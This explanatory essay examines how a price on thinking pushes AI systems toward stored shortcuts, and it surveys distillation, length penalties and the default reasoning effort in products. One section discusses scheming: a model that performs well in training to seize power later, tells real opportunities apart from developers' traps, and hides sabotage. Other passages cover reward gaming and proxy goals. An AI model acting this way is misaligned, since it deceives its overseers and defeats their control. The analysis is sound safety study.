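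Some links stay broken until someone notices. For instance, an update to the test program might make it count skipped tests as passed, affecting every later request. If such a break happens with probability $h$ on each request and someone checks every $n$ requests, the average cost per request is about $c/n+hnL/2$, which is lowest at $n=\sqrt{2c/(hL)}$. With one break in 100,000 requests and a loss of $5 for each bad answer, the developer should check about every 28th request, and with a loss of $50, about every ninth. The model needn't do these checks itself, since the developer can audit a sample of its work.

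### Habit and planning in animals

Animals face a similar trade-off. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rule for when an animal should plan and when it should act from habit. In their model, the habitual system stores an estimate of each action's value and how uncertain that estimate is. The planning system finds the true value but needs time $\tau$ to do so. The animal plans only if

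$$\text{VPI}>\bar R\,\tau,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward it earns per unit of time, and VPI, the value of perfect information, is what it would gain on average from learning the action's true value. Such knowledge is worth something only if it changes the choice, either because an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best or because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up.

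The inequality has the same form as $pL>c$, but $c$ is replaced by the reward the animal could have gained in the time it spends thinking. When rewards come quickly, the animal gives up more for each second of thought. A provider whose chips are all busy is in the same position.

Keramati and colleagues simulated a version of the devaluation test for habits in which the food becomes poisonous and none is delivered in the final test. After 40 rounds of practice, the simulated rat is still planning when the food turns bad, and it immediately presses the lever less. With 240 rounds of practice, it stops planning after roughly 100, so at first it keeps pressing as before. Real rats show the same pattern after moderate and extensive training.

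The simulated rat with more practice does eventually start planning again, but only after a lag. Because no food arrives in the test, its average reward falls, so it gives up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of its two options, pressing the lever and going straight to the food tray, also move closer together, which makes it more useful to know the true ones. The decision whether to plan relies on the habitual system's own estimates, which the poisoning left untouched, so an outdated habit can hide the need to check it. The lag could be longer for most deployed language models, because their weights stay fixed and bad results don't change the stored response until the developer retrains the model.

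In this model, practice alone doesn't turn an action into a habit. When two levers gave different foods of equal value, the simulated rats kept planning even after 240 rounds because it was never clear which lever was better. Real rats had also kept planning in an earlier experiment. This suggests that a language model would be most prone to stale shortcuts where one response was clearly best throughout training.

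Keramati and colleagues assume that planning always finds the exact value. A later paper, *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019), drops this assumption, and the switch from planning to habit becomes gradual, with experienced agents looking fewer steps ahead. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, people made choices in trials of 600 milliseconds. A learned sequence of responses affected their choices when it agreed or conflicted with the better option, but had little or no effect when both options were equally good or equally bad. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* that it is still unclear how the two systems interact under time pressure.

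### From a stale habit to a goal

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for poisoned food doesn't necessarily value lever-pressing. If someone took the lever away, a rat with only a habit would have no reason to look for it. Pursuing something for its own sake takes more than a stored response, because the system has to find new ways to get it.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that counts how often it has swept a dusty floor. This works well in training because sweeping a dusty floor makes it clean. Once deployed, the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust it just collected and sweep it up again. A robot with only a habit of sweeping would waste time on clean floors, but it wouldn't make them dirty. To do that, a robot has to represent swept dust as a target and search for actions that produce more of it. A stored shortcut therefore becomes a goal only if the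 search uses it to compare possible actions.

A price on thinking could encourage this step as well as hinder it. Working out which means serve a distant end is a form of search, and training can save the system that effort by making it value the means directly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of human evolution, which selects for the spread of genes, though people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later to see why it should avoid one.

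Suppose that in the toy model it takes 2 bits of search to trace how today's options affect the final end. A system with 5 bits would have 3 left for choosing a good action, but a system with only 2 bits would have none. The smaller system would do better with a stored list of things that usually serve the end, and could then use its 2 bits to pursue them.

Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". It makes a network less likely to search at all, but if the network does search, the penalty makes it more likely to optimise for a proxy, something that correlated with the intended objective in training. The penalty could even favour such a network over one that has the right objective and would perform better without the penalty. For this to happen, the proxy must track the objective fairly reliably in training, and the objective must take a long time to reason about.

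If this is right, the risk of stored goals would be greatest at an intermediate penalty on thinking, where a system can still plan but can't think long enough to check whether its target is worth having. With no penalty, the system could check whether its means still serve its ends. With a prohibitive penalty, it couldn't search for ways to pursue any target. This is an inference from the argument, not a measured result.

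Psychology has a rough counterpart to this division of labour. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) considers an arrangement in which habit selects the goal and planning works out how to reach it. This combines the low effort of habit with much of the flexibility of planning. It also lets an agent reason long and well towards a goal it adopted without thought, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system has reconsidered its goal.

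### How bad is it to treat a means as an end?

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that the damage from valuing a means as an end can be large, even when the agent values the right means. The paper's example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 per step and can try to reach the means, an intermediate state where it earns −1. Each attempt succeeds only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. From the means, the agent can move on to the end, where it earns a large reward $M$, and then it returns to the common state.

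Let $M$ be 100 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose that an error in the reward function gives 5 for being at the means instead of −1. The end still gives 100, twenty times as much, but a full round now earns about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means forever earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this faulty reward will stay there and get a true reward of −1 on every step, the worst possible result.

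Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion as the weight $\beta$ in a mixture of true reward and value,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ the value of a state, which counts the rewards it leads to later, relative to the long-run average. Scaling the mixture or adding a constant to it changes nothing. They prove that however small the confusion is, as long as it stays above some fixed level, the agent ends up with −1 per step once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, a weight of just over 2% on value is enough.

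This confusion can easily arise when a developer learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or want to be healthy. A common method assumes that choices reflect only immediate rewards, but people also choose things for what they will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that in an idealised case, with unlimited data on choices between single steps, this method learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

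In an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits the two conditions that Marklund and colleagues identify: the agent can't often return to the state with the high reward, and it can easily stay in, or return to, a state that is valuable only for what it leads to.

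The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real cases. Their paper is also about errors in the reward function and doesn't involve a price on thinking. It is relevant to stored shortcuts because a system that plans towards a stored means is like the agent with the faulty reward. A habit is less dangerous in this respect because it could keep a system at the means by accident, but wouldn't make it search for ways to stay there.

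The form in which a system stores its knowledge also matters. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best available one. An agent rewarded with the exact advantage still behaves optimally, because stopping at a means to the goal now counts as a mistake. But in experiments, agents did poorly when the learned advantage was approximate.

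### Does pressure for speed make scheming less likely?

A price on thinking might also make AI systems safer. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility that an advanced system performs well in training only to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Such a system must work out that good performance serves its long-term goal. It must also keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal, knowing that an apparent opportunity may be a trap set by its developers. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it must hide the sabotage. A system that cares about the task itself needs none of this extra reasoning, so pressure for speed may select against schemers.

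Carlsmith weighs the extra computation that scheming takes against an advantage schemers might have. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to scheme, so training could settle on a very simple one, which takes fewer parameters to store. For a rough estimate, he imagines a network that can do up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of these steps, it uses 0.1% of the computation. He puts the saving from a simpler goal at no more than a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. As a percentage, the extra computation looks a thousand times as large as the saving in parameters.

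The factor of a thousand compares a share of time with a share of storage, so it means little unless we know how training trades one against the other. Carlsmith presents the calculation as hazy and invites others to improve on it. He also notes that the network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its work on the task, which would take almost no extra time. And training may be too imprecise for a difference of 0.1% to matter. How early the developer stops training could easily have a larger effect.

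For models that write out their reasoning, the share spent on scheming depends on how much they are allowed to write. If the decision to play along took 50 tokens, it would use less than 1% of a 6,000-token chain of thought but a sixth of a 300-token one. Under a tight limit on reasoning, scheming would therefore take a much larger share than Carlsmith's figure suggests, as long as the model had to write the thought out each time.

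*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an online essay, argues that even this would probably not be enough. It describes a hypothetical model trained like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, but with a short passage of scheming at the start of each chain of reasoning. The essay forecasts a 75% chance that a comparable amount of training would fail to remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length. It gives other reasons for optimism about scheming. One is that the same weights produce both short and long reasoning, so a model that learns to behave well when it answers quickly will probably carry some of that over when it thinks for longer.

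One commenter disputed the essay's optimism, citing an OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about how its answers would be graded. The essay's author replied that the examples came from tests designed to tempt the model into breaking rules, and that scheming ought to show up in ordinary training too. The commenter thought it didn't because current models don't yet have hidden long-term goals. If that is right, the cost of the extra reasoning does little to explain the absence of scheming.

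A more basic objection is that a schemer could store its conclusions. Once it has worked out that it should do well in training, it can keep "do well in training" as a rule and skip the reasoning. Carlsmith notes that the stored rule would take up parameters, much as a goal does, so the system would save time but use more storage. Training might also fix the rule in place and gradually remove the original goal, since the goal would no longer contribute to performance. The system would then do well in training because of the rule alone, and would no longer be a schemer.

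Carlsmith thinks checking for an opportunity to seize power would be harder to store, because the answer depends on the situation and may change at any time. A system could still save effort by relying on a simple cue, as the coding agent can by looking for a function name that appears in no test file. But developers can plant false cues as traps, and telling these apart from real opportunities takes the careful thought that a price on thinking discourages.

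## How do developers train slow reasoning into faster models?

Training methods that make answers cheaper may remove the reasoning, shorten it, or reserve it for hard questions. These differences matter because a model that still reasons, even briefly, hasn't replaced deliberation with a stored response.

### Distillation

Suppose the coding agent has just seen every test pass. A large teacher model would then report success 70% of the time and check what the tests cover the other 30%. A single transcript would contain only one of these actions. In classic distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so it can pick up both tendencies from one example.

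Let $c$ be the text so far, $q(a\mid c)$ the teacher's probability for the next token $a$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid c)$ the student's. At each position, the student minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_a q(a\mid c)\,\log\frac{q(a\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid c)}.$$

This is zero when the two models agree, and large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher considers likely.

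A developer can also train the student on the teacher's written answers. This takes only text, so it works even when the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier work in which students closely imitated a teacher's style but lacked its competence.

With either method, the student usually trains on text it didn't write, but when deployed it has to continue its own text. Suppose it makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens and writes answers of 1,000 tokens. If it recovers from each mistake at once, an answer contains an average of 0.1 bad tokens. If it never recovers, because no training example showed how to continue after a mistake, the average is about 50. In this worst case, the number of bad tokens grows with the square of the answer's length, so the problem is most serious for long reasoning.

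On-policy distillation deals with this problem by letting the student write the answer and having the teacher grade it. Each token $y_t$ earns the reward

$$r_t=\log\frac{q(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)},$$

which is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did. The teacher writes nothing itself, so it can process the whole answer in parallel, like a prompt. Reinforcement learning on correct answers gives only one number for a whole attempt. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), laboratories prefer distillation because the feedback on every token makes training converge much faster. The makers of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, reported better results for their small models at about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning.

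The average of $r_t$ is the negative of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q)$, the same divergence with the two models swapped, called reverse KL. It penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. But as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, it does not account for outputs that the teacher produces and the student never does.

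Suppose the student reports success 99% of the time and checks the tests 1% of the time. The original divergence is 0.78, but the reverse is only 0.31. The student receives −0.35 when it reports success and 3.4 when it checks, but it rarely checks. Some developers compare all the probabilities at each position, so the student can learn to check without first trying it. Even then, the push towards checking is initially only about an eighth as strong as with the original divergence. A student with enough capacity and practice would eventually match the teacher either way, but with limited training, on-policy distillation could leave out a useful check that the student rarely makes.

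Laboratories now often use on-policy distillation to combine several specialists. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, covering skills such as mathematics, coding, search and safety. A routing rule sends each of the student's answers to the right teacher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of two experts, one trained for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Both laboratories used distillation to get many skills into one model, so the word "distillation" in a model report is not evidence that a laboratory gave up deliberation for speed.

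If the teacher reasons at length, the student usually learns to do the same, but each token costs less if the student is a smaller model. A student can also learn to reason more briefly from a teacher that does so. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a first experiment in which a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned from a version of the same model with shorter reasoning. The student's reasoning became shorter and its performance held up, although it got no reward for correct answers.

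### Dropping the steps

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to remove the reasoning altogether. System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' names for slow and fast thinking. They used Llama 2 70B as both teacher and student. They had the model work through each question in intermediate steps, usually several times, and kept only the answers on which its attempts agreed. They then discarded the steps and trained the model to give those answers directly.

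The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. For the judging task, accuracy means agreement with human judges.

| Task | Direct answer | With steps | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of words | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Track a coin through several flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
| Answer trivia despite a biased prompt | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |
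| Judge which of two answers is better | 32.0% (4) | 49.1% (2,118) | 58.4% (4) |
| Solve school mathematics problems | 7.6% (57) | 52.8% (270) | 7.1% (18) |

Token use fell most on the judging task. In the original method, the model listed criteria, scored the answers on each one and combined the scores. After training, the model did better with four tokens than it had with more than 2,000. It also became less likely to change its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

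When the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it already reached 69.5% on last letters, so more than half of the gain on that task came from practising it. On coin flips, the same control reached only 54.5%, so the improvement came from the intermediate steps.

The trivia result shows that a stored response can be better than the reasoning that produced it. The slow method first rewrote the prompt to remove the biased opinion and then answered. After training, the model ignored the opinion without rewriting the prompt. Accuracy rose even on questions whose prompts contained no bias, from 73.8% to 78.6%, though that test had only 50 questions.

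The method failed on school mathematics, where the student scored only 7%. About 57% of the answers in the training data were correct, so a student that had learned to produce such answers should have scored far higher. The method probably failed because each mathematics problem needs its own chain of calculations, while the other tasks need much the same procedure every time. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study that removed the reasoning steps gradually during training, which helped a lot but still gave worse results than written reasoning.

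*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of what can be compressed. It models reasoning as a random walk between statements. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements within a dense cluster. Hard steps, such as thinking of the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another and have only a small probability, proportional to $\varepsilon$. With $K$ clusters of about $M$ statements each, the walk takes roughly $KM/\varepsilon$ steps to reach its goal, because it spends most of its time moving within clusters.

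Kim and colleagues prove that a smaller model can learn a compressed map that keeps only the moves between clusters. Search can also find the hard steps, and further training can then make them more likely. If they become ten times as likely, the walk takes about a tenth as long. But Kim and colleagues also prove that one version of the task, in which the model has to compute an answer from the path, still requires a large amount of search at run time. Their setup is highly simplified, but it suggests that distillation can save a lot of routine work even where it can't remove the need to search.

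*Program Distillation* (2026) describes a more extreme form of removal, which turns a model's reasoning into an ordinary computer program that runs without a language model. Like the stored script for database questions that Weber and Taneja tested, the program can detect that a request calls for something else only if someone has written a check for that.

### Reinforcement learning with a price on tokens

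Most reasoning models learn by trying problems and getting a reward for correct answers. A developer who wants shorter reasoning can subtract a cost for length:

$$R=A-\lambda n,$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, and the model can answer with 500 tokens or with 6,000.

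| | Short answer: accuracy | Short answer: average reward | Long answer: accuracy | Long answer: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 88% | 0.875 | 92% | 0.860 |
| Hard questions | 30% | 0.295 | 70% | 0.640 |

On easy questions, a short answer earns a higher reward because a long one gains only 0.04 for accuracy and loses 0.055 for the extra tokens. On hard questions, the accuracy gain from a long answer far exceeds the token penalty. A model that can distinguish easy questions from hard ones therefore learns to reason at length only on the hard ones. Otherwise, it has to use one length for all questions. If fewer than about 4% of them are hard, short answers earn the higher reward overall, and the model loses 40 percentage points of accuracy on the hard questions.

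Even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model answer each question several times. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies that difference. In a group of two correct answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 6,000, the short one scores +1 and the long one −1, however small $\lambda$ is. If every answer is wrong, the shortest gets the best score, which teaches the model to give up quickly on problems it can't yet solve.

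Researchers have tried several ways around such problems. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one penalty that is milder on long answers and another that adjusts its size to the model's current accuracy. A third method puts a target length in the prompt and rewards the model for staying close to it.

Niu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *BARD*, let the user set a limit of $b$ tokens for the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 first wrote long solutions, and another model compressed each of them to several lengths. A student with 8 billion parameters learned from these examples how much reasoning fits into a given budget. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with the reward

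$$R=A\times\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(b-L)+1,\,0,\,1\big),$$

where $L$ is the length of the reasoning, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the reward falls, and "clip" keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.001$, a correct answer earns the full reward if its reasoning stays within the budget, half the reward at 2,500 tokens, and nothing from 3,000 tokens. Because the formula multiplies, a wrong answer always earns zero, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly. It also has no reason to use less than the budget.

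The student mostly kept to budgets between 500 and 8,000 tokens, so the user can choose how much to shorten its reasoning. Its accuracy rose with the budget, and at small budgets it did better than a model whose reasoning the researchers cut off at the limit.

In *ORBIT*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason at four lengths. They began with a large limit on length so that the model could concentrate on accuracy. Then they halved the limit several times, training the model thoroughly at each stage and giving no reward for answers that didn't fit. The expected reward is the probability of finishing within the limit multiplied by the accuracy of the answers that do finish, so the model can raise it by improving either. Cutting the limit too abruptly can push the model into what the researchers call "survival mode", in which it resorts to the shortest, most trivial solutions.

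This produced one expert for each limit. The researchers merged the experts into a single student and used on-policy distillation to teach it to reason like the expert for the mode named in the prompt. The results below are for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The averages cover five benchmarks, including the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

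| Mode | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15,800 | 70.3% | 77.1% | 74.4% |
| Low | 2,700 | 54.0% | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| Mid | 5,300 | 61.4% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| High | 8,000 | 66.2% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Extra high | 13,500 | 71.7% | 78.2% | 74.5% |

The low mode uses 83% fewer tokens than the original model. It scores 30 percentage points lower on AIME but less than three points lower on MMLU-Pro, so the average loss doesn't show how much the loss varies by task. The extra-high mode is slightly more accurate than the original with 15% fewer tokens, which suggests that some of the original reasoning was unnecessary. When the researchers tried to train all four modes together by reinforcement learning, the three longer modes became almost the same in behavior.

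*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach for a widely available family of models. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for its three reasoning modes, each with its own length penalty and limit. It then combined them through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for the previous version.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Smarter not Harder*, a different team despite the names, tried to reserve long reasoning for hard questions. Their method, IBPO, limits the average cost over all questions and lets the model decide where to spend it:

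$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le B.$$

The limit $B$ implies a penalty per token, which is the value of $\lambda$ at which the model just stays within the limit. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 51% on a set of mathematics problems. The trained models scored 4.1 percentage points higher with 2.16 times its budget and 5.7 points higher with 4.32 times its budget. These gains were about twice those from using the same budget to generate several answers and take the most common one.

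*When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) trains a separate controller to choose between a fast and a slow model, leaving both unchanged. The fast model answers first, and the controller checks the answer for signs of uncertainty. It calls the slow model only if the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra tokens. In a test with 5,000 mathematics problems, the controller called the slow model on 8.2% of them, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 48.9%.

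Of the 410 answers that the controller replaced, about 111 went from wrong to right, but about 60 must have gone from right to wrong, so the net gain was small. Replacing the answers to the same number of randomly chosen questions lowered accuracy to 46.8%, so the slow model was on average worse than the fast one in this set-up. The experiment shows that a controller can pick out useful cases, but it gives little evidence of how large the gain could be with a stronger slow model.

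Developers are also extending length penalties to agents, which may take many turns to finish a job. According to *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), earlier methods penalised the total number of tokens and worked mainly on simple jobs such as web search. The paper proposes a method for coding agents that discourages unproductive turns while trying to preserve the share of problems they solve. Checking what the tests cover is unproductive in most of the coding agent's runs, so a flat penalty could discourage the agent from checking even when it needs to, unless it learns to recognise those cases.

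### Curating training data for brevity

A developer can also teach a model to be brief by choosing concise training examples. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, describes short correct answers as "cached cognition". The term is a loose analogy with amortized inference, in which most of the computation happens during training.

The experiment used models that read images as well as text, with about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. At each size, DatologyAI trained one model on a public data set and another on its own curated version, keeping the underlying language model and the training procedure the same. It compared them with other open models on 20 benchmarks and estimated the computation per correct answer as

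$$\frac{2N\bar n}{\text{accuracy}},$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $\bar n$ the average number of output tokens. These are the results for models with about 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Trillion operations per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated data | 32.5 | 69.1% | 0.41 |
| Ordinary data | 59.6 | 54.9% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 108.9 | 71.9% | 1.30 |
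| Qwen3.5-4B | 1,284 | 70.4% | 14.58 |

The curated model was almost as accurate as Qwen3.5-4B and needed about a thirty-fifth of the computation per correct answer. At DatologyAI's assumed hardware prices, a million correct answers cost $1.34 with the curated model and $47 with Qwen3.5-4B. But Qwen3.5-4B is easy to beat on cost, because it reasons at length by default and DatologyAI didn't test it with reasoning switched off. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct was more accurate than either model and cost about three times as much per correct answer as the curated one.

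The comparison between curated and ordinary data is more informative because only the data differ. After adjusting for answer length, the models trained on curated data were still 17.6 percentage points more accurate, averaged over the three sizes (95% interval 13.3 to 21.8). So curation improved the answers as well as shortening them. DatologyAI sells this kind of curation. The benchmarks also mostly involve short answers about images, so the savings may be much smaller for a coding agent or a long conversation.

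The benefit of reasoning depended on the task and the size of the model. DatologyAI divided the benchmarks into eight groups by ability. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning model beat the curated model by at least two percentage points in four groups, including by 17 points in mathematics. At 4 billion, it led by that margin only in reading text and documents, while the curated model was ahead in four groups.

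The experiment doesn't show that the curated model has stored the results of reasoning. Neither the curated model nor its counterpart trained on ordinary data reasons at length, so the shorter answers didn't replace any deliberation in that comparison. The reasoning model comes from another company with different training data, and it got different questions wrong. DatologyAI concludes that curation doesn't simply compress reasoning and that developers should treat reasoning as a separate skill to train.

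DatologyAI also suggests using records of real requests to choose training data for the next model. If the deployed model keeps using many tokens on the same kind of question, the developer can add concise answers to such questions. This would save the most money on common requests. But a rare exception, such as the untested refund function, can look much like a common request. If the curated examples contain only the usual cases, the next model will learn to answer the exceptions quickly too.

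## How much thinking do widely used AI products do by default, and what sets it?

Developers can train one model to reason at several lengths, and the company that serves it then chooses how long it reasons by default. OpenAI has changed this default in ChatGPT, its chat assistant, and Anthropic has changed it in Claude Code, its coding agent. Both companies gave reasons, and long waits seem to have been part of the reason in each case. Anthropic restored the old default within five weeks, but ChatGPT's free users still get a quick answer unless they ask for more thought.

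### ChatGPT's router and what replaced it

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a router, a program that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of people using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) quoted these figures and commented on how few people had used the old menu. Curiosity about a new model may have contributed to the rise, but most of the free users who got reasoning had probably not asked for it.

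ChatGPT Plus subscribers soon wanted more than the 200 reasoning messages a week their plan allowed, and Altman promised to raise the limit after a backlash, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit*. By 13 August the limit was 3,000. Users could now also choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and Altman expected most to want Auto, as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported.

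On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, and anyone who wanted reasoning had to select it from a menu of tools. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI rolled back the router. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money, though it quotes OpenAI's release note, which gives the purpose as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* draws on a WIRED report in which a person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a hard question. OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by their feedback,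 free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that the router might return for free users once the technology had improved.

All of these could be true, since a long answer costs the company more and makes the user wait, which can be frustrating. The claim about daily use matters most for the argument about competition, but it comes from one unnamed source. Even if the number of daily users did fall, the wait may not have been the only cause. Gizmodo reports that many regular users found GPT-5 lacking in personality and resented having a program choose the model for them.

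As a safety measure, the router also sent messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI said this was no longer necessary because GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety benchmarks. The company stopped having the router check each message for distress and relied instead on what the fast model had learned in training.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for everyone. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes Instant as "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people" and compares the new version with its predecessor on a school algebra problem. A user has solved $\sqrt{x+7}=x-1$, got $x=3$, and asks whether the working looks okay. The answer is wrong, since $\sqrt{10}$ is not 2. Both models first approve the work, then substitute 3 into the equation and find that it fails. The older model wrongly concludes that the equation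 has no solution. The newer one identifies the user's mistake in moving all the terms to one side and finds the right answer, $(3+\sqrt{33})/2$.

This is progress, as OpenAI says, but the model approved the work before checking it. A model that reasons before its visible answer has a chance to avoid that. The exchange also shows that a model on a fast setting can still deliberate, because this one did its checking in the answer itself. But OpenAI was making those answers shorter at the same time, which leaves less room for thinking when a model can work in steps only in its visible answer.

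The next change came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that one billion people used ChatGPT each week and announced GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, as the default for free and Go users. These users got unlimited text chats and a Think button, which makes Luna reason for longer. Plus and Pro subscribers got the much larger Sol and a slider to set how much it thinks. Sol produced both their instant and slower answers, which had previously come from separate models.

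Free users can use the Think button as often as they like in text chats (Engadget, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*), but they get only one level of extra reasoning and no slider to adjust it (Engadget, *ChatGPT*, 2026). The button reached the web version on 14 August (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). It is harder to find on a phone, where users have to open the plus-sign menu and select "Think harder" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*).

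So free users gained access to more thinking, but the default remained a quick answer. In OpenAI's internal tests on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna, the new default, than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the old one. This result doesn't show how many of the remaining errors Luna would have caught with Think switched on, which we would need to know to detect excess reliance on stored responses.

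Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported on 8 October that OpenAI was bringing its next generation of models to free accounts. But an OpenAI help page that already covers GPT-6 lists Luna as the model for free and Go users, with or without Think. Subscribers can choose Instant, Medium, High or Extra High, and some plans also offer Pro for difficult tasks and longer jobs.

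On 23 November OpenAI began offering GPT-6.2 in ordinary chats on paid plans. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026), the model scored 65% on specialist tasks at the lowest effort setting, up from 52% for GPT-6. OpenAI is thus improving its lowest-thinking setting as well as selling more thinking to users who want it.

Paid ChatGPT subscribers who move the slider up for more thinking will soon have less usage left for coding. From December 2026, their plans will have a single allowance, measured in tokens, for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Demanding tasks and stronger models generally use more of it, but Instant chat uses none, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. OpenAI expects that most users won't run out more often than before. It had not disclosed the size of the allowance when Keverenge (2026) wrote about the change in late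 November, in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*.

### Claude Code's month at medium effort

Claude Code has an effort setting, and Anthropic chooses the default. When Anthropic added its Opus 4.6 model to Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default to high. For some users, the model then occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what happened next.

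In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much quicker on most tasks. It also avoided occasional very long waits and made users' allowances last longer. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default in Claude Code and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed at medium. On 7 April it reversed the decision, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". By late April the default was high for most models and "xhigh", one step above high, for the new Opus 4.7.

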